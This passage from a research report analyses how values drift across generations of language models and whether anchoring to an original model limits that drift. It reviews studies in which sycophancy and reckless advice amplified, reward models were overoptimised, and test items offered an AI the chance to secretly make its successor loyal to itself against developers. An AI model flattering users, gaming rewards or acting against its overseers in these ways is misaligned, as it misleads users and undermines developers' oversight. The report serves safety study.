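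A compromise is to use an average of all the models so far as the reference. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, worry that when each round's model becomes the reference for the next round of DPO, errors in the preference data pass into every later objective. They build each new reference by averaging the weights of every model so far, including the first. If averaging weights simply averaged the means, with equal shares, the mean in the example after t generations would be 0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), which is 0.59 after ten generations and 0.90 after fifty. Growth that slow might be tolerable, though it never stops, because the original's share of the average keeps falling. The shares in Fu and Xue's method are also not equal. Training sets them to fit the latest preference data, so the first model isn't guaranteed any share.

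### When the reward pressure grows

A fixed reference with a fixed weight bounds drift only while the reward slope a stays bounded, because the limit a/λ assumes a constant slope. If the slope doubles, the limit doubles and the divergence quadruples. Suppose the slope rises by 0.2 each generation, from 0.2 in the first to 2.0 in the tenth. After ten generations, the chain that uses only its predecessor as a reference reaches a mean of 11. The chain with the split penalty reaches 8.3, a divergence of about 34 nats from the original. It then moves by about 1.4 in the next generation and eventually by nearly 2 in each. A full weight of 1 on the original allows a shift of 2 at the tenth generation and 0.2 more in each generation after that.

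Pressure could realistically grow if a developer scaled up the reward or added rewards for many new tasks that happen to favour the same habit. Lowering the weight has the same effect, since the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to weight.

The developer could raise λ in step with the slope or, more simply, cap the total KL divergence from the original and adjust the weight in every generation to meet that budget. In the example, a budget of 0.5 nats holds the shift to 1, whatever the slope. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β this way in their GPT-2 work, but against a reference used for only one run. A budget measured from each predecessor would fail as the fixed weight does. At 0.02 nats per generation, it allows a divergence from the original of 2 nats after ten generations and 50 after fifty.

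### Mixing in samples from the original

The loop of picking outputs and retraining can also have an anchor. In each round, a share α of the training data comes from a fixed reference, which could be human text or the first model, and the rest comes from the picked outputs. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the divergence from the reference stays bounded in every round if α is large enough.

The reason is simple. When a person picks one of K outputs, the picking can make any output at most K times as likely as before. Let M be the highest ratio that any output's probability can reach relative to the reference. One more round gives at most α + (1 − α)·K·M, and setting this equal to M yields

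M = α / (1 − (1 − α)·K)

The bound M is finite and positive only when α exceeds 1 − 1/K. With K = 2 and α = 2/3, M is 2, so no output becomes more than twice as likely as under the reference, and the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Two-thirds of the data always comes from the reference, so every output also stays at least two-thirds as likely as under the reference.

In the poem example, when flattery earns a reward of 1 and each pick is between two answers, flattery rises from 10% to 92% in ten rounds without reference data. With two-thirds reference data, it settles at 12.5%. The proof that reference data protects the chain requires more than 75% of each generation's data to come from the reference when choosing the best of four outputs, and more than 90% when choosing the best of ten. With a smaller share, the chain might still behave well, but the proof doesn't cover it.

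In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) reached the same threshold when the people who pick have different tastes and make mistakes. Above it, each round brings any two chains closer together, so all chains converge to the same endpoint, and small errors in the reward move that endpoint only slightly. Without reference data the chain still converges, but a small error can change where it ends. Suppose two answers are equally likely and equally good, but the reward wrongly favours one by 0.1. Under the large-K formula, the odds after 50 rounds are e⁵, or 148 to 1, so a reward error too small to notice in a single model would determine the behaviour of the whole line.

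The penalty formulas and the mixing result both assume that each model reproduces its training distribution exactly. Real models don't, and a successor with a new architecture may depart from its data in new ways.

### Why KL divergences cannot be chained

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to any third point. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this with coins in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose a trusted coin never lands heads. A base model imitates it but, with limited data, gives heads a 1% chance. The divergence from the trusted coin to the base is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A new model that copies the base exactly has zero divergence from the base, but its divergence from the trusted coin is infinite because it sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never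 does. The same construction works for any positive limit on the first two divergences, however small.

For an anchor, the trusted coin represents the people who wrote the training text. Pretraining keeps the forward KL from human text to the base model small, and the penalty keeps the reverse KL from the successor to the base model small. Keeping both small does not bound how far the successor is from those people. Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem about how much a capable agent can do within the penalty.

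In a chain of generations, every divergence is measured from the new model to the old one, so the last model's divergence from the original can't be infinite unless one of the steps is. It can still be far larger than the sum of the steps. Suppose the original model gives some kind of output a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is easy to reach in text, since twenty tokens at 1% each have that probability. The next model gives it 0.02%, and the one after that 0.75%. The divergence is about 0.017 nats for the first step and 0.020 for the second, so both are within a limit of 0.02. The third model's divergence from the original is about 0.65 nats, roughly 18 times the sum of the steps. Making the original probability smaller raises this divergence without limit, even if no step exceeds 0.02 nats.

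Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, does obey the triangle inequality, but it gives little more help. By Pinsker's inequality, a step of 0.02 nats allows a total variation of at most 10 percentage points. After ten such steps the bound is 100 points, which rules out nothing. Records of small differences between neighbouring models therefore can't replace a direct comparison with the original model, so someone has to keep it in working order.

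### Chains of learners

Drift can occur without any reward, because each learner learns from the previous one's output. Cognitive scientists call this iterated learning and have used it to explain how languages change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners. The first sees some sentences, infers a language that could have produced them, and produces new sentences for the second, which does the same for the third, and so on. All the learners share a prior, meaning the probability they assign to each language before seeing any sentences. If each learner samples a language in proportion to its probability given the data, then over many generations the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability. This holds whatever the first language was and however much data passes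 between learners.

Their example with two languages can be restated for two dispositions, frank and flattering. Suppose a learner has a 98% chance of being frank if it trains on a frank model's output, and a 1% chance if it trains on a flattering model's output. The long-run share of frank models is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one-third, whatever the first model was like. The gap between the chance that the current model is frank and this long-run share shrinks by 3% per generation. Even though each frank model has a 98% chance of producing a frank successor, a chain that starts frank has only an 82% chance of being frank after ten generations and a 48% chance after fifty.

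Experiments with people support the theory. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes one in which the first participant saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next participant. By the ninth handover, the points followed a rising line. *Iterated Learning* (2007) also reports that chains of participants learning mathematical functions converged on the learners' own expectations.

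This matters most for anchors in which every generation restarts from the original weights. Restarting fixes the learner's starting point, which acts as its prior. The theory then predicts that a chain running through training data will drift towards whatever the original weights and the training method make easy to learn. That may be quite different from how the first model in the line behaved after post-training. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an experiment with such a chain. The same frozen base model was fine-tuned in each of ten generations on text from the previous one, and the text still changed measurably. The biases listed in the paper include preferences for frequent forms and for simple ones. Neither preference is a human value, and human text contains much that is rare and irregular.

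Language models are not Bayesian learners, however. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that the chain may therefore degenerate, losing the original data, instead of settling on a prior. Griffiths and Kalish found that if learners choose the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between generations. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes how such chains can amplify a weak bias until nearly every language shows it. A slight bias in the learner could therefore become strong over successive models, and an audit of one generation would give little warning of this.

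One way to preserve the original is to use more data at every handover. Chazelle and Wang prove that if the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the generation number, the first language can be made to survive forever with any chosen probability below 1. Suppose frankness has the prior of one-third from the example, and the two dispositions are half as far apart as they could be on Chazelle and Wang's scale. Keeping frankness with 95% probability would then take about 77 examples in the first generation, 113 in the tenth and 150 in the hundredth. The number of examples needed grows slowly, but the result assumes ideal learners and a finite list of possible languages.

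Some direct contact with the original model can also limit drift. If each new learner in the frank and flattering example has a one in ten chance of learning from the original frank model instead of its predecessor, the long-run share of frank models rises from 33% to 84%.

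## Experiments on chains of models

Several groups have trained short chains of real models. The models' training was brief, noisy and incomplete, whereas the drift formulas assume exact learning. None of the groups compared a chain anchored to its original model with an otherwise identical unanchored chain, so their evidence on anchoring is indirect.

### Copying a predecessor's outputs

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows stronger when each model is trained on the previous model's outputs. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They first gave a model one of seven traits by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples written by another model. The traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and gushing tone ("bliss"), pessimism about Nvidia's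 shares, and misalignment (reckless financial advice). One sycophantic example congratulates a user who has replaced all their books with rocks. This seed model then wrote training data for the next model, and each later model did the same for its successor.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's. That threshold screens out noise but misses slow drift, since a trait that rose by two points per cycle would need eight cycles to count.

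In the supervised version, each cycle started again from the same initial weights and fine-tuned them on the previous model's answers to questions about everyday dilemmas, so only the data passed from one model to the next. Traits mostly persisted or faded, and the exceptions depended on small details. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, the lucky trait grew in a small Qwen model. With 26 seed examples, it had fallen almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

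Larger datasets made traits more stable. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in a longer test it lasted at least 20 cycles. Every model in those chains started from weights without the trait and relearned it from its predecessor's text. Restarting from the original weights can therefore keep a trait from growing without removing it, because the training data passes it on. Chazelle and Wang's theorem also implies that passing on more data preserves whatever the chain started with, including faults.

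A second set of experiments used documents instead of chat answers, to imitate AI-written text leaking into later pretraining. Each model continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and the next model trained on the resulting documents. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials, five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, traits grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50.

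Roe and colleagues also used new random seeds to rerun the supervised cases in which a trait had amplified. When they kept the same seed model, the trait amplified again in 43 of 170 reruns, and hopelessness grew in 36 of 60. When they retrained the seed model as well, only one of 170 reruns amplified. This second result is less reassuring than it looks, because a retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify. The seed datasets were so small that, for hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples took the model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly.

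Amplified models usually became less coherent. Roe and colleagues think this naturally limits amplification because a developer would notice. The luckiest model eventually wrote little except strings of lucky emojis, and misaligned models became terse and repetitive. Sycophancy was an exception, as some amplified models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Those answers would be much harder to catch by checking quality alone, and real users may reward them.

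### Preferring the newest model's answers

Traits grew much more reliably under DPO. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model's weights and used that model as the reference. Roe and colleagues intended this setup to imitate a company that keeps updating a deployed model while its users come to prefer whatever the newest version does.

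The chains used a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and four of the traits. The bliss trait grew strongly and the lucky trait grew in most settings, while misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely changed. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, though sentences became very short by the fourth cycle in the example examined. Growth also occurred when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back, so it did not depend on taking them from the initial model.

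When every cycle restarted from the initial model, most of the growth disappeared. The only exception was the setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset for each cycle, where the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

Restarting mattered much less for supervised training. A chain that kept training one model on its own documents without restarting showed no significant amplification. The split between runs where hopelessness grew and runs where it collapsed was the same whether or not each cycle restarted. The reliable growth therefore seems to need both a preference signal and something carried over from the previous model.

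### Starting weights and reference models

The DPO result looks like strong support for a fixed reference, but restarting changed two things at once. Roe and colleagues always used the model that a cycle started from as its reference, so they tested two of the four possible combinations:

| Each cycle starts from | Reference is the previous model | Reference is the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model's weights | Traits often grow | Not tested |
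| Initial model's weights | Not tested | Traits mostly stay flat |

An anchored line of models would usually belong in the top right cell, because developers want to keep the gains from earlier training while measuring drift from the original model.

A short calculation suggests that the reference did little of the work. Suppose preferred answers come from a distribution P and rejected ones from Q. For any two answers y and y′, the odds that y is the preferred one are P(y)·Q(y′) to P(y′)·Q(y). Under DPO's assumptions, this matches a reward of ln(P(y)/Q(y)), plus a constant. If training reaches its optimum, the new model is

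best(y) = reference(y) · ( P(y)/Q(y) )^(1/β) / Z

Here P is the previous model and Q is the initial one. In the poem example, the initial model flatters 10% of the time. If the seed model does so 12% of the time and β is 0.4, the largest value Roe and colleagues tried, the flattery rate over three cycles would reach 16%, 29% and 73% with the initial model as the reference. With the previous model as the reference, it would reach 19%, 58% and 99.9%. In both chains, the rate would rise faster with a smaller β.

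In theory, then, the restarted chain should also have amplified, because the preference data rewarded distance from the initial model and that reward grew as the chain moved. It mostly didn't, probably because training was short. In the main experiments, each cycle made a single pass over at most 160 pairs, two at a time, for at most 80 small updates. Restarting kept every model within one such run of the initial weights. Training each generation for longer might weaken this protection, and the one restarted setting that did amplify was also one of the most aggressive. The calculation assumes that DPO fits the preferences perfectly, so it can't settle the matter, but it does show that a chain can amplify even with a fixed reference.

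Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another. They also propose interleaving DPO with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset, because a token-level KL penalty may not stop slow drift in broader dispositions. They have not tested that combination.

### Retraining the reward model in each round

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often collect new human preferences between rounds of training and retrain the reward model on them, so the reward changes along the chain as well as the model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated this process with a 410-million-parameter language model and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters, so the experimenters could measure how far the proxy reward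 had departed from the preferences it was meant to capture.

Each of the four rounds consisted of collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions, training a new reward model and running 6,000 steps of RL. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the model had moved about 200 nats from its reference. Later rounds avoided this collapse when each restarted from the original fine-tuned model, because the new reward models' training data included answers from the more heavily optimised models. Training the reward model on preferences from all rounds worked best. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

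Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of starting each round:

- Restarting from the original supervised fine-tuned model was the most robust.
- Continuing from the latest model was the worst. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had also become less varied, which left RL fewer alternatives to choose from.
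- Starting from a blend of the weights of the latest model and that model's own starting point improved steadily on average, but it could not rescue runs that had gone badly wrong. It did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues think it might eventually match restarting.

Restarting each round from the original model is robust because the next model doesn't inherit weight changes from a bad round. It doesn't inherit them from good rounds either, so it has to relearn everything within the same number of steps, and only the improved reward model carries progress forward. Wolf and colleagues call this a limit on flexibility. It would be a serious limit for a company whose models improve by building on months of earlier post-training.

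Wolf and colleagues' experiment is also weak evidence about the KL penalty. They set β to 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02. Under the preference formula they used, a reward gap of 0.02 means that a rater prefers the better answer about 50.5% of the time. The penalty hardly constrained the model, so the robustness came from the restart and the new preference data. In the runs with blended weights, the reference changed each round because they measured the KL from that round's new starting point. In the restarted runs, the reference had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the study didn't measure distance from a base model in either case.

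### Measuring drift from the first version

Monitoring requires fewer resources than a penalty. A developer can compare each version with the first one and stop when the difference becomes too large. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a model that repeatedly improves its own work. They measure drift from the initial model rather than the previous one, so that noisy changes between neighbouring versions don't hide a long-term trend.

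The Goal Drift Index measures how far the current answers differ from the original ones in meaning (weighted 0.38), overall distribution (0.29), formatting (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The loop stops if the index passes a threshold (0.44 in the reported results) or if other checks fail. With Qwen3-8B on 189 problems and up to 20 cycles, quality scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 on questions that test truthfulness. Drift rose early, levelled off within about five cycles and stayed below the threshold on average.

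The paper describes no change to the model's weights. In each cycle, feedback on the last answer goes into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The "improved model" is apparently the same network with a different prompt. The experiment therefore measures how much answers change under repeated revision, which provides little evidence about habits learned through training. The index also counts corrections as drift, because correcting a wrong answer changes its meaning.

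The safeguards may not have caused the results either. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the loop without them and only argue that it would probably drift more. They also give inconsistent figures for the share of problems that converged, 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another, both with a count of 173 out of 189. They acknowledge that if the initial model is already misaligned, the index measures distance from a misaligned starting point. An anchor shares this basic limitation.

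### Where real pipelines move a model's values

Experiments on chains of toy models don't show which parts of ordinary post-training change values the most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. At many points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral.

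Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, the same model's probability of a neutral answer barely rose, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues think the WildChat models became neutral because GPT-3.5 often gave neutral answers. If so, one company's older model passed a tendency to other developers' models through ordinary training data.

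By comparison, they describe the changes from standard preference data as minimal and attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers taking similar stances. That description seems too strong. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO, a common RL algorithm, and by 27 with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model, but by one point with DPO.

To test whether stronger signals would move the models, Bhatia and colleagues made 9,453 pairs of opposing answers. When the preferred answers were supportive, support on immigration rose by 53 points with DPO, 15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO. The three methods ranked differently on the two kinds of data, and SimPO, the only one without a reference, did not always cause the most drift. The methods also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reference.

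The clearest evidence comes from varying β within PPO. A large β kept stances close to the reference and a smaller one let them move further, so the penalty can hold values in place during a single run. Under DPO, however, a smaller β produced less drift. The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite, which is another sign that short DPO runs stop well before reaching the optimum.

In all these runs, the reference was the model that had just finished supervised fine-tuning. No penalty applied during the stage when stances changed fastest, and the study covered a single training pipeline with no successor model.

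Commercial model lines do have successors. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts, written by 26 professional testers to elicit harmful answers, to two models from each of four developers. Their human raters produced 82,256 harm ratings. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer changed as follows:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Earlier rate | Later rate |
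|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The paper gives a second set of rates for the older models that doesn't match these, though both sets show the GPT and Claude lines getting worse and Pixtral getting better. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, so some of the increase could come from developers deliberately reducing refusals rather than from drift.

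Ford and colleagues could reach the models only through the companies' interfaces, so they can't attribute any change to a particular cause. Between releases, a developer may change the pretraining data, architecture, reward models and the filters around the model. Outsiders usually don't know what reference, if any, a company used in training. The comparison shows that behaviour can move in either direction between generations, but not whether an anchor would have prevented the movement.

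### The missing experiment

A direct test would run all four combinations of starting weights and reference on the same task. Wolf and colleagues' setup is a good basis because its gold reward model gives a score that the model isn't trained on. The proxy reward should have a small, known bias, such as a slight preference for flattery, that stays the same in every generation. In the DPO chains, by contrast, the preference data had a stronger effect as the models moved away from the original.

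The chains should run for at least ten generations, since an anchored chain and an unanchored one can look alike at first. Ten generations with eight random seeds for each of the four combinations would take 320 training runs, compared with the 32 that Wolf and colleagues used for most of their methods. A university laboratory could probably manage this with models of a few hundred million parameters. At every generation, the researchers would measure the KL divergence from the original base model, the rate of flattery on questions outside the training set, and the gold score.

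The experiments would also need to vary the length of training and use a penalty strong enough to matter. If long runs reach the optimum, the formulas predict that the starting weights won't affect the outcome, so flattery would level off in both chains that use the original model as the reference and keep rising in both that use the previous model. If flattery stays flat in the restarted chains even when the previous model is the reference, then the restart, not the penalty, is preventing the rise.

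Another version of the experiment should pretrain every successor from scratch, as a change of architecture would require. One small Pythia base model could anchor a series of larger models. Each successor would also train on some text generated by its predecessor, to test whether a penalty on outputs can limit habits learned from that text.

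## How human the base model is, and how long it stays usable

The case for an anchor rests on the assumption that a base model represents humanity because people wrote its training text. People did write nearly all of the text used to train models whose data predates November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but recent base models also learn from a great deal of text that earlier models wrote. Even a base model trained only on human writing reproduces people's faults along with their judgment, and its knowledge becomes more outdated every year.

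### How much of the training text comes from AI

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the web, and four groups have recently run AI detectors on samples of it. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the digital marketing agency Graphite, averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples English websites by the month they first appeared in the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrects its results for the detectors' errors.

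| Study | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites first archived around mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |

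AI text makes up a far larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, because a crawl also collects old pages. The figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is rough because, according to Pew Research Center, which published the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random subset.

Visokay's group got more than twice Bestvater's overall figure from the same archive a month later. Part of the gap probably comes from the group's correction for AI pages that detectors miss. That correction is imperfect. For 2019, when hardly any AI text existed, it still gives AI shares of 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites are.

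AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) also reported. Its share of all pages is still rising because human pages from before 2022 make up a shrinking part of each crawl. Visokay and colleagues put the increase at 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text.

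Developers add much more AI text on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes its training data in unusual detail. The team trained four of its six models on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of these (45%) are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. The synthetic text includes reasoning on 250 million maths problems, 259 million programming tasks, and documents that demonstrate planning or weighing alternatives. The team left most of it unchecked because it considered an error such as 2+2=5 to be one bad token among many good ones. If AI also wrote a tenth of the remaining text, its share of the corpus would be about half.

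Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee, was trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of those rephrase web documents, for example by turning them into questions and answers. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, it made up about two-fifths of the total. Rephrasing probably preserves the facts and opinions in human text better than the wording.

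Developers do this partly because they are running short of good human text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a supply of high-quality human writing that no longer grows as fast as the computing power for training. *It's All Training* (2026) presents an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

### Why a new base model is not the same anchor

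If a developer trained a new base model for every generation and used each one as the anchor, drift would return through the training text. In the poem example, the first base model flatters 10% of the time, and post-training with β at 0.5 raises that to 45%. If 55% of the next pretraining corpus is human text and the post-trained model writes the rest, the second base model will flatter 26% of the time. The table shows what happens if this repeats with the same reward and β.

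| Generation | New base model | Trained against its own base | Trained against the first base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 26% | 72% | 45% |
| 3 | 38% | 82% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 84% | 45% |

The base model's flattery rate settles at 44%, because the human share of the corpus stops it from rising further. By then, the model meant to serve as the anchor flatters more than four times as often as people do. A penalty ten times as strong would hold the rate at about 12%. The example also assumes that the synthetic text contains as much flattery as the model's chats do. Much real synthetic text is maths and code, so less flattery would carry over. The calculation also ignores the well-known loss of quality from repeated training on model output.

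Recent base models have also begun to resemble assistants. The K2 Team adds chats and transcripts of agents at work during mid-training, a second stretch of pretraining on more carefully chosen text. After mid-training but before any post-training, its largest model averaged 92.1% on an instruction-following test. Four comparable post-trained models from other developers scored between 91.4% and 94.3%. A developer who wants a human reference should therefore freeze the model before mid-training or use an older one.

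The choice of checkpoint also matters. One checkpoint of a small *K2-Horizon* model scored about 28 points lower than its predecessor on a knowledge test, and the next checkpoint recovered. The drop did not show up in the training loss. Before freezing an anchor for decades, a developer should test several neighbouring checkpoints.

### Human faults and human writing about AI

People lie, flatter and bully in writing, and a base model learns to predict all of it. A reverse KL penalty is small when a successor drops a rare fault, as the poem example showed, but it is 0.69 nats when the successor drops a fault that appears in half of the anchor's outputs.

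Base models also learn what people write about AI, including science fiction about hostile machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing changes how a model behaves when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. They call a base model's mix of good and bad behaviour in a given role its alignment prior. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training text, and varied only the material about AI:

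- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data.
- For a third model, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, equal to about 1% of the tokens.
- For a fourth, they added the same amount of text in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well.

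The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of which serves an AI's own interests against its developers' wishes. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The added documents covered only situations from the article questions, so the textbook questions show whether the effect generalises.

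| Model | Bad choice, article questions | Bad choice, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes a model expect bad behaviour from AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate to just above 50%. The clearer result is that the model's choices can shift strongly when 1% of the training text shows AI systems considering a bad action and rejecting it. This worked better than removing discussion of AI.

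The effect survived post-training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training was nearly as effective as adding them throughout, with the post-trained models making the bad choice 15.2% and 13.2% of the time respectively. The improvement came with a drop of 2 to 4 points in average scores on seven ability tests.

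Each version was trained only once, so it's unclear how much of any difference is due to chance. The tests also only require a model to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. None of the models went through RL, which modern developers rely on heavily.

These results mean that the choice of an anchor's training text also affects AI behaviour. If the rates are treated as probabilities on a single question, a successor that makes the bad choice 9% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.31 nats for behaving better than an anchor that makes it 45% of the time. Removing text about AI from the anchor's corpus lowers that penalty and keeps the corpus human-written. Adding good examples lowers it further, but AI models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the examples that worked here. A developer could instead have people write them,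 or prompt the anchor to continue the words of a thoughtful person instead of an AI assistant. Tice's study did not test either idea.

### Whether base models write like people

An anchor would also be less useful if base models departed from human style as much as post-trained ones do. Mahapatra (2026) makes roughly that claim in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*. He had models write 1,000 pieces each on a range of topics, counted 24 features of style, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a sample of human text. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do.

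Four base models had matching post-trained versions. The average ratio changed as follows:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The high p-values show only that the test failed to detect a difference, though Mahapatra reads them as a sign that post-training does not worsen the departure from human style. The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and in all four the post-trained model departed from human frequencies on more features. The test had little power because the averages depend on extreme values. OLMo's post-trained version wrote headers about 2,100 times as often as the human sample, and that feature accounts for more than four-fifths of its average.

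The five base models in the study departed from human frequencies by more than 10% on 15 to 20 of the 24 features. Some of this difference comes from the prompts, which asked for explanatory essays far more often than people write them. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into", a phrase also typical of chatbots, about 178 times as often as it appeared in the human sample. Its training text may have contained chatbot output, but the comparison can't show this because the human sample came from a different corpus. Mahapatra compared only two of the base models, Pythia-410M and OLMo-1B, with samples of their own training corpora. Pythia-410M, the smallest model, came closest to its sample, with an average ratio of 1.1, while OLMo-1B's ratio was 8.1. A developer would therefore have to measure a candidate anchor's style directly instead of inferring it from the training text.

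### How an anchor ages

A frozen anchor gives low probability to anything that became true after its training text ended. Suppose a user asks who holds some public office. The successor names the current holder 99% of the time, while the anchor gives that name a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty for this correct answer is about 6.8 nats, more than ten times the penalty for flattering half the time in the poem example. Putting the relevant news into the anchor's prompt would remove much of this penalty, but the developer would have to know which news each answer needed.

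Languages cause a similar problem. If the anchor's corpus held little Yoruba, the anchor would give low probabilities to good Yoruba sentences, and the penalty would push the successor towards whatever poor Yoruba the anchor could write. New tools add formats the anchor has never seen, which affect the penalty as described earlier. Norms also change, and updating the facts doesn't fix that. An anchor from 2021 would keep pulling its successors towards the attitudes of 2021 wherever people have since changed their minds. The anchor is partly meant to resist changes that come from training, but the penalty applies equally to changes that reflect human opinion and changes caused by a fault in the reward.

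### Freezing, rebuilding or replacing

The simplest remedy is to freeze one model and accept its age. This keeps the reference exactly fixed, and the developer can apply the penalty only to subjects where age matters little. However, the frozen model becomes weaker relative to each new generation.

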